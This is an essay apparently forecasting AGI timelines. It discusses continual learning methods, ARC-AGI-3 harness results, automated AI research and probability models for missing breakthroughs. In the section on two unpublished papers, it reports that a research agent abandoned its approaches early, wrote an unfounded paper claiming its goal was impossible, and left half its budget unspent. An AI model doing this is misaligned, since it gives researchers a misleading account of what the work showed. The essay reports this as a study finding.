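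Retrieval keeps the full record outside the model, and a separate program searches it and puts whatever seems relevant into the model's input. Meta researchers introduced a version for LLMs in 2020, called retrieval-augmented generation. People can keep the record as long as they want, and they can read, correct and delete what's in it. The model's weights never change, so there is no catastrophic forgetting.

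A stored note is useless, though, if the search doesn't find it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this "functional forgetting", and it gets more likely as the collection fills up with repeated, outdated and contradictory entries. Models can also bring up notes that aren't relevant. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes an informal test in which Claude ignored an irrelevant note about an apple, while Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, always mentioned it.

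Companies already sell models partly on their memory. In October 2026 Meta introduced Muse Wonder with a feature called Active Memory, which it says can carry what matters to a user across conversations and bring back details relevant to the task. In the announcement, Meta gives no figures for the feature and doesn't explain how it works. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #190* that the model's benchmark results were excellent but that their presentation looked suspicious, and that it was too early to judge. Meta claims that Muse Wonder can remember users, but not that it gets better at a job by doing it.

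*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes testing for that by giving two copies of an agent the same series of tasks, letting one keep its memory and resetting the other between tasks. If the first copy increasingly outperforms the second, its memory is producing something like learning. Many existing benchmarks check only whether an agent can answer questions about its past. LongMemEval, on which GPT-5 did so well with outside memory, is one of them.

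Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes what a network computes without changing its original weights. Suppose one layer has a table *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. LoRA keeps *W* fixed and uses *W* + *BA* in its place, where *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Developers then train 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The added weights take up no more storage than a short phone video, and they can hold a style or habit that would be hard to describe in a note. Removing them restores the original model exactly.

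Somebody still has to collect examples and run the training, then repeat both when a new base model comes out. LoRA also has limited capacity. Transformer compares it to sticking notes in a cookbook, which works for adjusting recipes but would be hopeless for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual. If a system uses several sets of added weights, it may pick the wrong one, and merged sets can conflict.

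Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, goes further and lets part of the network learn while people are using it. Next to the frozen core sits a small memory module whose weights, *M*, change as text comes in. In slightly simplified form, each update is

*M*_new = (1 − *α*)*M*_old − *θ*∇*ℓ*.

Here *ℓ* is the module's error in recalling the latest piece of text, and ∇*ℓ* points in the direction in which that error grows fastest. A surprising piece of text produces a large ∇*ℓ* and so changes the module a lot, while a predictable one changes it very little. *α* controls how quickly old memories fade, and *θ* sets the size of each step.

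Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, extends the idea to a network whose parts learn at different speeds. The fast parts adapt to the current text, while the slow parts hold more durable knowledge. The brain seems to do something similar. The hippocampus quickly stores new events in patterns that overlap very little, while the cortex learns slowly.

These modules need much less computing power than an enormous context window, but they have a fixed size, so new memories eventually crowd out old ones. To make the memory last beyond one conversation, a developer would also have to save a separate module for each user. Surprise is also a poor guide to importance. A typing error in an invoice may be more surprising than the remark that a client closes its books in June. The models in the original Titans paper had at most 760 million weights, so the paper doesn't show how well the method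 would work in a leading LLM.

Sutton favours a method that keeps training the whole network. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. He, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in 2024, mainly to address a different problem. Networks trained on one task after another gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. In each of a long series of tasks, the networks they tested had to tell two types of picture apart. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th.

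Continual backpropagation tracks how much each unit contributes and occasionally resets a few of the least useful ones to random values. Networks trained this way kept learning new tasks well, with little extra computation. But the experiment measured how well they learned the next task, not how much they remembered of earlier ones. Resetting a unit that contributes little this month could erase something needed later, such as how to prepare the annual accounts. Sutton's description of the problem as "totally curable" therefore goes well beyond this evidence.

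Any method that changes weights during use also makes mistakes harder to undo. A company can delete a bad note, but it can't easily find and remove a bad lesson spread over a million weights. Malicious users could teach a shared model to be racist, as Transformer points out. A company might therefore hold back a continual learner even if it works, or give each customer a separate copy.

### ARC-AGI-3 and outside memory

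Outside memory had its most striking success on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that ARC Prize released in March 2026. Each puzzle is a small game with several levels, played on a coloured grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by experimenting and use what it learns on the early levels to finish the later ones. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it needs compared with people, who can solve all the games.

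GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI investigated the result in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the reasoning and compacting the oldest part of the record instead of dropping it. Its score on these games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

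In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared two harnesses by running the newer model in each on unpublished games. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the reasoning storage and compaction that OpenAI designed for its own models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
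|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The weights were the same throughout, so the difference within each row must come from the software around the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row. With no extra reasoning, Astra did far better on the adapter than with maximum reasoning on the standard harness. On this test, keeping track of earlier thoughts helped more than thinking longer about each move.

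ARC Prize switched on both of the adapter's features together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The comparison also tests more than memory. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so the standard harness puts them in conditions they weren't trained for. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness anyway because it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve these games using only the notes it chooses to keep.

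Better memory was not enough by itself, either. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help in July and reached 38.3%, although on a different set of games. Astra was a much better player even on the standard harness, where both models had the same handicap. It scored 62.7%, compared with Sol's 7.8% about two months earlier. Other results suggest that a harness can sometimes make up for a weaker model. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its software, against 30.16% officially. TNW reports that Opus 5 also cleared every level using a harness built by Nvidia. Harnesses like these may supply much more than memory, such as tools for writing and running code.

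Neither ARC Prize result is continual learning in Patel's sense. The notes apply only to a single game, and Astra starts the next one with its weights unchanged. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals. Within those limits, memory was close to being the last thing Astra lacked, and adding it was nearly enough. Office work has no fixed endpoint, and it is much less clear what to remember. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi, in *AI #197*, found more intelligent but in many ways less useful.

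### Memory as the cornerstone

Some researchers still make the strongest case for memory. Park (2026), in *Position*, calls explicit memory "the cornerstone" for bringing LLMs to AGI. Explicit memory is memory of facts and events. Implicit memory consists of habits and skills, such as riding a bicycle, that we build up slowly through practice. Park argues that training an LLM closely resembles forming implicit memories, because it is gradual, driven by errors and spread across the whole network. In people, long-term planning, symbolic reasoning and awareness of one's own thinking depend on explicit memory and the hippocampus. He concludes that LLMs can't get these abilities from statistical learning alone. In his view, a model that works out 17 × 6 step by step is like someone moving beads on an abacus by rule, with no idea what the numbers mean.

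The results in mathematics make the part about symbolic reasoning hard to accept, unless one accepts that a model can prove a major theorem without reasoning. Evidence from people also supports Park less than he suggests. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new events, but his intelligence test scores stayed above average. He could follow a conversation and solve a problem in front of him, using what he had learned before the operation.

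Molaison was in roughly the position of an LLM with frozen weights, and his case suggests that explicit memory matters less for reasoning in the moment than for building on earlier work. He could hardly have kept the bookkeeper's job. His case therefore supports Park's claim less than it supports Patel's narrower one, that people are useful largely because they accumulate experience. Both are claims that memory is necessary for AGI, and neither gives a reason to think it would be sufficient.

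### Arriving by degrees

Patel came to doubt that it would be. In June 2025 he wrote that solving continual learning would cause a huge jump in the value of AI. Copies of one model could do every job in the economy and pool what they learned, so the model might soon become a superintelligence in effect, without further improvement in its algorithms. That comes close to saying that current systems with continual learning would be more than AGI. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

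By December Patel expected continual learning to develop more gradually, as in-context learning had. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, and researchers are still improving that ability. He thought a company would probably release something in 2026 that it called continual learning. He expected it to be real progress that competitors would soon copy, but thought human-level continual learning might still take another five to ten years.

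He also thought the benefits of pooling would shrink. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from their work, but the millionth would rarely meet anything the others had missed. So he imagined himself in 2030 admitting that the models had made great progress on his favourite problem and saying, "We also need X, Y, and Z". He expected this because people had already treated general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning as the last obstacles, and models had acquired a good deal of all three but still could not automate most office work.

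Patel's forecast about continual learning is much the same as Benson-Tilsen's objection to all the proposed ingredients. If continual learning arrives by degrees, premise 2 of the argument, "X will be available soon", is true of a weak version and perhaps false of the version that AGI would need, as with self-play. A commenter on the December essay described a possible series of weak versions, in which companies that now update their models every few months would do so every month and then every week, until somebody found a better method.

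The commenter's view is plausible because most of the methods already in use provide part of continual learning. Notes store facts, added weights store habits, and context lets a model adjust quickly within a session. Researchers have also begun to combine these methods, for instance by training a model to behave without a set of notes as it did when it could read them. The model would then retain what it learned from the notes, but the training would bring back the risk that it forgets what it learned earlier.

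### Learning too slowly

A system that never stopped learning could still be a poor employee if it learned too slowly. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the computer game StarCraft II in 2019. It first learned by copying human games, then trained on about 60,000 years of self-play, counting all the copies that trained together. A professional player has perhaps ten or twenty years of practice. Some top players suspected that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because its opponents met it repeatedly and learned its habits. Continuing to train it during those matches would not have helped much, because it would have needed thousands of games to learn what its opponents learned from a few.

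The objection is severe for office work. If an arrangement that only one client uses comes up once a month, an assistant that needed a thousand examples would take more than 80 years to learn it. By then the client would have changed the arrangement or gone out of business. On this view, sample efficiency is the important ingredient, and continual learning is worth little without it.

The commenter on Patel's essay suggested that, in some cases, a company could run tens of thousands of copies, pool their experience and retrain the model on it. If a skill takes a thousand times as much experience as a person needs, ten thousand copies together would still learn it ten times as fast as one person. The commenter admitted that this fails for skills that nobody can practise in bulk, such as winning a war. It also fails for the one client's arrangement, since ten thousand copies can't all keep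 the same client's books.

Amodei agreed with Patel that models need vastly more text than any person reads, and called this a puzzle. But he thinks the comparison is misleading, because a baby's brain starts with a great deal already in place from evolution, while a network starts from random weights. He places training somewhere between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning somewhere between long-term and short-term human learning. On this view, a model could be extremely slow to train but still learn quickly afterwards.

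ARC-AGI-3 gives this some support. On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after models could solve the games. So at least one model can already learn from no more experience than a person needs, within a session and in a world with simple rules, but it is difficult to make that learning last.

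Patel asked Amodei why companies pay for special training on everyday programs such as Slack if models can learn so quickly in context. Amodei replied that Anthropic doesn't want to teach every skill separately. It hopes that training on enough different tasks will produce general ability, as training on enough different text did for GPT-2. Patel could fairly say that, for learning on the job, this is still a hope. One test would be whether models trained on more kinds of task also learn an unfamiliar one faster after release.

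### Doing without it

If Lambert is right that scaling will give models an equivalent of human learning "for free", nobody needs to solve continual learning as a separate problem. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a similar argument by analogy with flight. Aircraft fly without flapping their wings, and an AI might likewise learn without changing its weights. Long context windows, good retrieval and a capable model that decides what to keep might be enough for any practical purpose.

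The comparison is partly fair, because an employer cares about results. But aircraft can't do everything birds can, such as land on a branch, and a method that works differently may also fail in different places. Patel guesses that written notes will be weakest where experience is hardest to put into words, and that programming makes them look better than they are because it consists of text. The biologist with her slides would be a good test. She may be unable to explain how she recognises a macrophage, but a model that could look back at a few hundred of her labelled slides might not need an explanation.

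Mowshowitz made a different point from Lambert's. He wrote that LLMs "stuck without continual learning at essentially current levels" would still have a transformational impact. That could be true even if AGI requires continual learning, because a technology can change the world without being able to do everything a person can. But it contradicts another claim Patel made in June 2025, that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if all progress stopped then. Nobody can check that estimate, because progress didn't stop. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on the company's own research tasks between March and October 2026 without anything like human continual learning, so the lack of it has not yet kept models from becoming more useful at real work.

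Lambert and Patel disagree about something people will eventually be able to observe. Patel's standard is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would. He didn't specify how it must learn these things, so a model with frozen weights and excellent notes could qualify.

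## AI research by AI: the ingredient meant to supply the others

AI research by AI is also on Benson-Tilsen's list of nine ingredients, but unlike memory and continual learning, it would not have to be part of a finished AGI. People who make this argument only have to believe that automated researchers would quickly find whatever is missing, not that current systems plus automated research are AGI. Discovering another gap therefore weakens this argument much less than the others, because the automated researchers could look for that missing ingredient too.

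The doubtful premise is now about speed. If people working alone would need *T* years to find the missing parts, and AI makes the search *s* times faster, the search takes *T*/*s* years. If *T* is 40, doubling the pace shortens the wait to 20 years, and a tenfold speedup shortens it to four. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both *s* and *T*, and nobody knew *T* to begin with. But if each improved AI speeds up work on the next, *s* keeps growing, and if it grows fast enough, *T* matters much less.

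### Taking over the mallet

Demski used this argument as his second answer to the whack-a-mole objection. He wrote to Tsvi that LLMs might keep basic limitations compared with people and still become good enough to take over the search for solutions. AI companies concentrate on programming and agents partly because they need those skills to automate their own researchers' work. As AI takes over the laborious parts, the researchers have more time to think creatively, so changes as large as training on human feedback, or training models to reason, come more and more often.

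He credited the *AI 2027* scenario with persuading him that uneven progress would be enough. By his account, it argues that LLMs only have to keep improving at the abilities that AI research requires, and their other abilities can catch up later. On this view, an AI might be bad at running a bakery until shortly before it could run one better than anyone. The fact that agents play video games badly is an objection to this argument only if AI research needs the same skills.

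Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a more ambitious version, in which AI systems handle the whole cycle of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing the finished model. Some analysts regard such systems as a critical threshold. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that it might not, because each discovery may make the next one harder to find, or the process may run short of something that AI can't supply.

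### The part that stays slow

Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 80/10 + 20 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can never exceed fivefold. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human code review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce found much the same. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. In some teams,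 reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026).

AI might at least learn to do code review. But the remaining 20% of the work might instead be the part that produces new ideas. In that case, the researchers in the example used to spend 20 days in every 100 on ideas and now spend 20 in every 28. If ideas arrive in proportion to the time people spend on them, the researchers have 3.6 times as many each year, and a search that would have taken 40 years takes about 11.

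Benson-Tilsen accepted that AI can speed up the research that leads to AGI, but thought it unlikely to do so by more than about a factor of two. He argued that the research depends on ideas of a kind that most people never have, a lucky person has once, and only a very rare genius has several times. Such ideas usually take deep knowledge and a long struggle, so ten times as much spare time doesn't produce ten times as many. If he is right, a company could finish its projects 3.6 times as fast but still get the crucial ideas at nearly the old rate, and the 40-year search would take almost as long as before.

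Demski replied that LLMs are already slightly creative and should become more so as they grow. If that is true, a company could get ideas of this kind by running a great many copies of a model, even if each copy had one only once in a thousand human working lifetimes. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August 2026. The reply fails if the true rate is zero. Running many copies would also help less than one would expect from their number, because copies of one model tend to share blind spots, as KataGo's did.

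### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents handle the part of research that takes judgement. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that wasn't yet public, so it couldn't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the question, then graded the result as they would a conference submission. The test also resembles how many forecasters expect researchers to use agents, by handing over whole projects and judging the results.

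The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure of the personas that LLMs adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data going into a certain kind of model has changed in character. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and access to graphics chips for its experiments.

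The agents did all the engineering, except that the researchers had to fix one bug in the harness. The agents repaired their own crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, which is roughly what happened to AutoGPT in 2023.

The papers scored two and one out of six, both clear rejections. The agents had started well, with ideas much like the authors' own early ones. But they tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them as soon as the results were poor. The agent working on the detector rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had 110 hours left, but instead of looking for a better approach, it wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had tried to build could not work. Viet Nguyen,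 who co-wrote the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults as the human graders, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

These failures were in the part of the work that the calculation left unchanged, but they don't quite match Benson-Tilsen's diagnosis. He expects AI to lack new ideas, while these agents had reasonable ideas and gave up on them too easily, a fault that may be easier to correct. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could supply the reward for training better researchers, much as a program that checks answers does in mathematics. Their reviewers consistently rejected the drafts, but both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

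Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the researchers who designed the test disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures, although that agent did find realistic data. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research.

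AI's research judgement seems to be improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But choosing a good next step is easier than recognising, four days into a project, that the whole approach is wrong.

### Looking for an ability one lacks

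In December 2025, Patel wrote that he found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would discover the algorithm for AGI, which people have been seeking for most of a century. Human researchers get better at research as they do it, and they remember what went wrong months earlier. Kirgis and colleagues mention an experiment at Epoch AI in which leading models, including Opus 4.8, kept notes on a complicated board game but still hadn't improved after 30 attempts.

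A researcher may be able to discover how an ability works without having it. Evolution produced children even though it can't learn as they do. Models with frozen weights have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Most AI experiments end in a score, so an agent could try thousands of changes to a learning method and keep the ones that score best, without understanding much about why they work. Cunningham and colleagues think that a system pursuing benchmark scores in this way might come across a method for learning from few examples and updating its weights after release. The system's progress on narrow tasks could then quickly extend to almost everything.

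This requires a score that measures the right thing, but many memory tests measure only recall. The search must also be much faster than evolution was. Patel's objection is stronger against fully automated research than against Demski's version, in which human researchers, who can learn, still choose the direction.

### Experiments and chips

A thousand extra researchers won't help much if they all have to wait for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. Small experiments can't always replace large ones, because some improvements show their full benefit only in very large models. Good data may also run short. One researcher they cite argues that most progress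 in algorithms is really progress in data.

The best reply is that better research also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. On one estimate, the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls by two-thirds each year, so a year later the same chips can run three times as many experiments at that level. A good researcher also learns more from each experiment. More capable AI brings in more money, which buys more chips. The world's total AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

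It is unclear how far clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Two economists tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic thinks a shortage of chips or energy is unlikely to stop progress because the curves show no sign of flattening. But the curves would flatten only after a shortage had begun, so this isn't much reassurance. Politics could also cause a shortage. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects.

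### What the companies measure

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, Claude "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

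IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at these figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, messages and other documents, and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels, so Anthropic's own product graded its own contribution. A grading error might affect February and August equally and leave the trend intact, but outsiders can't tell.

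In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work and doesn't directly measure how quickly it gets done. An agent could lead a task that a person would have finished just as fast, or one that nobody would have bothered with. OpenAI's claim that same month to have built an automated "research intern" has a similar limitation. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities.

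Evidence of faster progress was more modest. In May 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was clearly helping researchers in the field get more done, though the gain was probably too small to speed up progress by much. In September, Anthropic reported that it had not seen AI double the pace of progress for a sustained period.

METR published a higher estimate on 5 November, after working with Anthropic from August to October. It had access to details of training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR estimated the pace of progress at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the range at 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration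 to the use of AI in research, and did not think faster growth in computing power explained it.

This is closer to Anthropic's finding than it first appears. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, still less than double. Globaia adds that METR's estimate is higher mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models.

Anthropic's staff gave much larger figures in informal polls, with some saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR had warned in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that people often misjudge how much faster they work, but the staff's figures need not be badly wrong. If 45% of the work ran 12 times as fast and the rest didn't change, the whole would run only about 1.7 times as fast.

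METR's study supports an important part of Demski's argument. Anthropic's researchers were using AI mainly as an assistant, so AI can apparently speed up AI research considerably before it can do the research alone. Benson-Tilsen's limit of two was about research that leads to AGI, and he said he was making almost no claim about how fast companies like OpenAI could do what they were already doing. METR measured the latter, using an index of benchmark results, so its figure of 1.9 doesn't refute him, even though it is close to his limit. The index's tasks are easy to check, which METR says may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better.

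Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors, and METR acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgement more than usual. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes more generally that existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of it depends on what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track more than benchmark scores, including the share of research spending that goes on capital.

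### Whether the process can sustain itself

A single doubling of the pace would halve the wait for AGI, whatever its length. The boldest forecasts need more than that. They need progress to keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stays the same, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. They estimate what this would take in three steps, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

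1. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. So a 1% increase in effort has gone with about a 1% increase in efficiency.
2. A 1% increase in efficiency raises a model's score on the index by about 0.065 points.
3. For the process to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must increase research effort by at least 1%. That works out at about 15% for each full point.

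Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI saved engineers any time. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is roughly 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would make the true figure lower still.

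They call the calculation very rough. The 9% is also an average over a period when the effect was probably growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that its researchers find the help valuable.

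Crossing the threshold might still produce only what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". AI will probably be better at improving some parts of a training system than others. If the programs that run on the chips are already 50% efficient, for example, AI can make them at most twice as efficient. Once the easy parts are nearly perfect, the difficult ones limit how fast the whole system improves, just as the untouched 20% limited the research project.

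The acceleration could also be confined to narrow abilities. AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a program can check, which include much of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues show that the efficiency of algorithms could keep accelerating while broader abilities did not accelerate at all. The reasoning that Demski took from *AI 2027* needs those broader abilities to catch up eventually. If they don't, a company might train each new model faster and more cheaply than the last and still not have one that could learn the bookkeeper's job.

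## From missing ingredients to dates

How long it takes to find the missing ingredients depends heavily on how many there are and whether researchers can look for them all at once. People who say "we just need X" usually estimate when X will arrive and use that as their date for AGI. A simple model shows how much later AGI would arrive if X isn't the last ingredient.

### One, two or three

Suppose each ingredient takes five years to find on average, and the chance of finding it in any given month never changes. The wait then follows an exponential distribution, and the chance of finding one ingredient within *t* years is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/5). For five years, the chance is 63%. It is more than half because a few very long searches pull up the average.

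If *k* ingredients must come one after another, the chance of having them all within *t* years is

1 − *e*^(−*x*)(1 + *x* + *x*²/2! + … + *x*^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!).

The part after the minus sign is the chance that researchers have made fewer than *k* discoveries by then. If separate teams look for all of them at the same time, and the searches are independent, the chance is

(1 − *e*^(−*x*))^*k*.

| Ingredients missing | In turn, 5 years | At once, 5 years | In turn, 10 years | At once, 10 years |
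|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% | 86% | 86% |
| 2 | 26% | 40% | 59% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 25% | 32% | 65% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 10% | 5% | 48% |

Hassabis's "one or two" breakthroughs could therefore mean a 63% chance of AGI within five years if one is needed, or a 26% chance if two are. With five ingredients, the order of work matters more than the number. AGI within ten years has a nearly even chance if researchers can look for all five at once, but is very unlikely if they have to find them one at a time.

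Reality is probably somewhere in between, since companies can work in parallel only on the gaps they already know about. The constant monthly chance also describes waiting for an idea better than it describes a planned engineering project, which gets closer to completion as people work on it.

### When nobody knows the number

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people are too quick to assume that the current benchmark is the last one. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, he told Rob Wiblin that there may be one more layer of capability to master, or ten. Suppose a forecaster gives each of those an even chance, and the layers come in turn at an average of five years each. She can average the two results:

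*P* = ½*P*₁ + ½*P*₁₀.

This gives a 32% chance of AGI within five years, nearly all of it from the possibility that only one layer is left. If she had used the average number of layers, between five and six, the formula would have given less than 0.5%.

Her median would be about 22 years, but that figure is misleading. If one layer is left, AGI will almost certainly arrive sooner, and if ten are left, it will probably take nearly 50 years. She should put only about a 4% chance on it arriving between 15 and 25 years from now. If five years pass without AGI and she learns nothing else, her probability that only one layer was missing should fall from 50% to 27%.

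Ord's own median forecast is 2038 for AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of scientific progress. His 80% interval runs from about three years to more than a hundred.

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen wrote that if he were to build such a model, he might start with "a mixture of Erlang distributions of different shapes". An Erlang distribution of shape *k* describes the total wait for *k* events in a row, as in the first of the two formulas for *k* ingredients. He would then adjust the timescale for changes in the number of people doing original AI research. If that number doubled and the newcomers were equally productive, five calendar years would count as ten, and the chance of finding two ingredients in turn in those five years would rise from 26% to 59%. Automated researchers could have the same effect.

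He never built the model, and he described his probabilities as little better than guesses, but they look like a mixture over different numbers of missing ingredients. If eleven ingredients had to be found one after another, averaging five years each, the median would be close to his 2075, but the chance of AGI within 15 years would be about 0.03%. He gave 3% to 10% for the first ten to fifteen years. An 8% chance that only two ingredients are missing would make up the difference. In a comment under *Views on when AGI comes*, he allowed that one more insight about how to tie things together might be all that is needed. In another, he put the chance of AGI by 2045 at roughly 20%.

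He also considered AGI more likely to arrive in 2037 than in 2027. If only one ingredient is missing and the wait for it is exponentially distributed, next year is always the most likely year, but with three ingredients found one after another, the most likely time is ten years away. His own reason was that he expected some of the people working on scaling to turn to more basic questions about intelligence if scaling stopped producing results.

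### Lindy's law

Sceptics often argue that LLMs can't become AGI, that AGI requires a new paradigm, and that it is therefore far away. In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that the conclusion doesn't follow even if the first two claims are true, because the timing depends on how new the paradigm has to be. LeCun, as Alexander reads him, would keep deep learning and replace LLMs, which would take a change about as large as the introduction of the transformer. A more thorough sceptic might think AGI needs a change as large as deep learning itself.

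To estimate the wait, he used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has already lasted. The transformer was nine years old, so a comparable change should take about nine more years. He dated modern deep learning to 2010, so a change as large as that should take about sixteen. He gave a 25% chance of a change comparable to the transformer within three years, and the same chance of one comparable to deep learning within five.

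Those figures follow if we imagine arriving at a random moment in the gap between two big changes. There is then a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter of the gap. In that case, the nine years since the transformer make up at least three-quarters of it, and at most three years remain. For deep learning, sixteen years leave at most five and a third. In general, if *T* years have passed, the chance that the next change comes within *t* years is

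*t* / (*t* + *T*).

Under this formula, *T* is the median wait, and the average is infinite because extremely long waits are too common. If the average remaining wait instead equals the time elapsed, the chance is 1 − (*T*/(*T* + *t*))², and the 25% points come even sooner, at 1.4 and 2.5 years.

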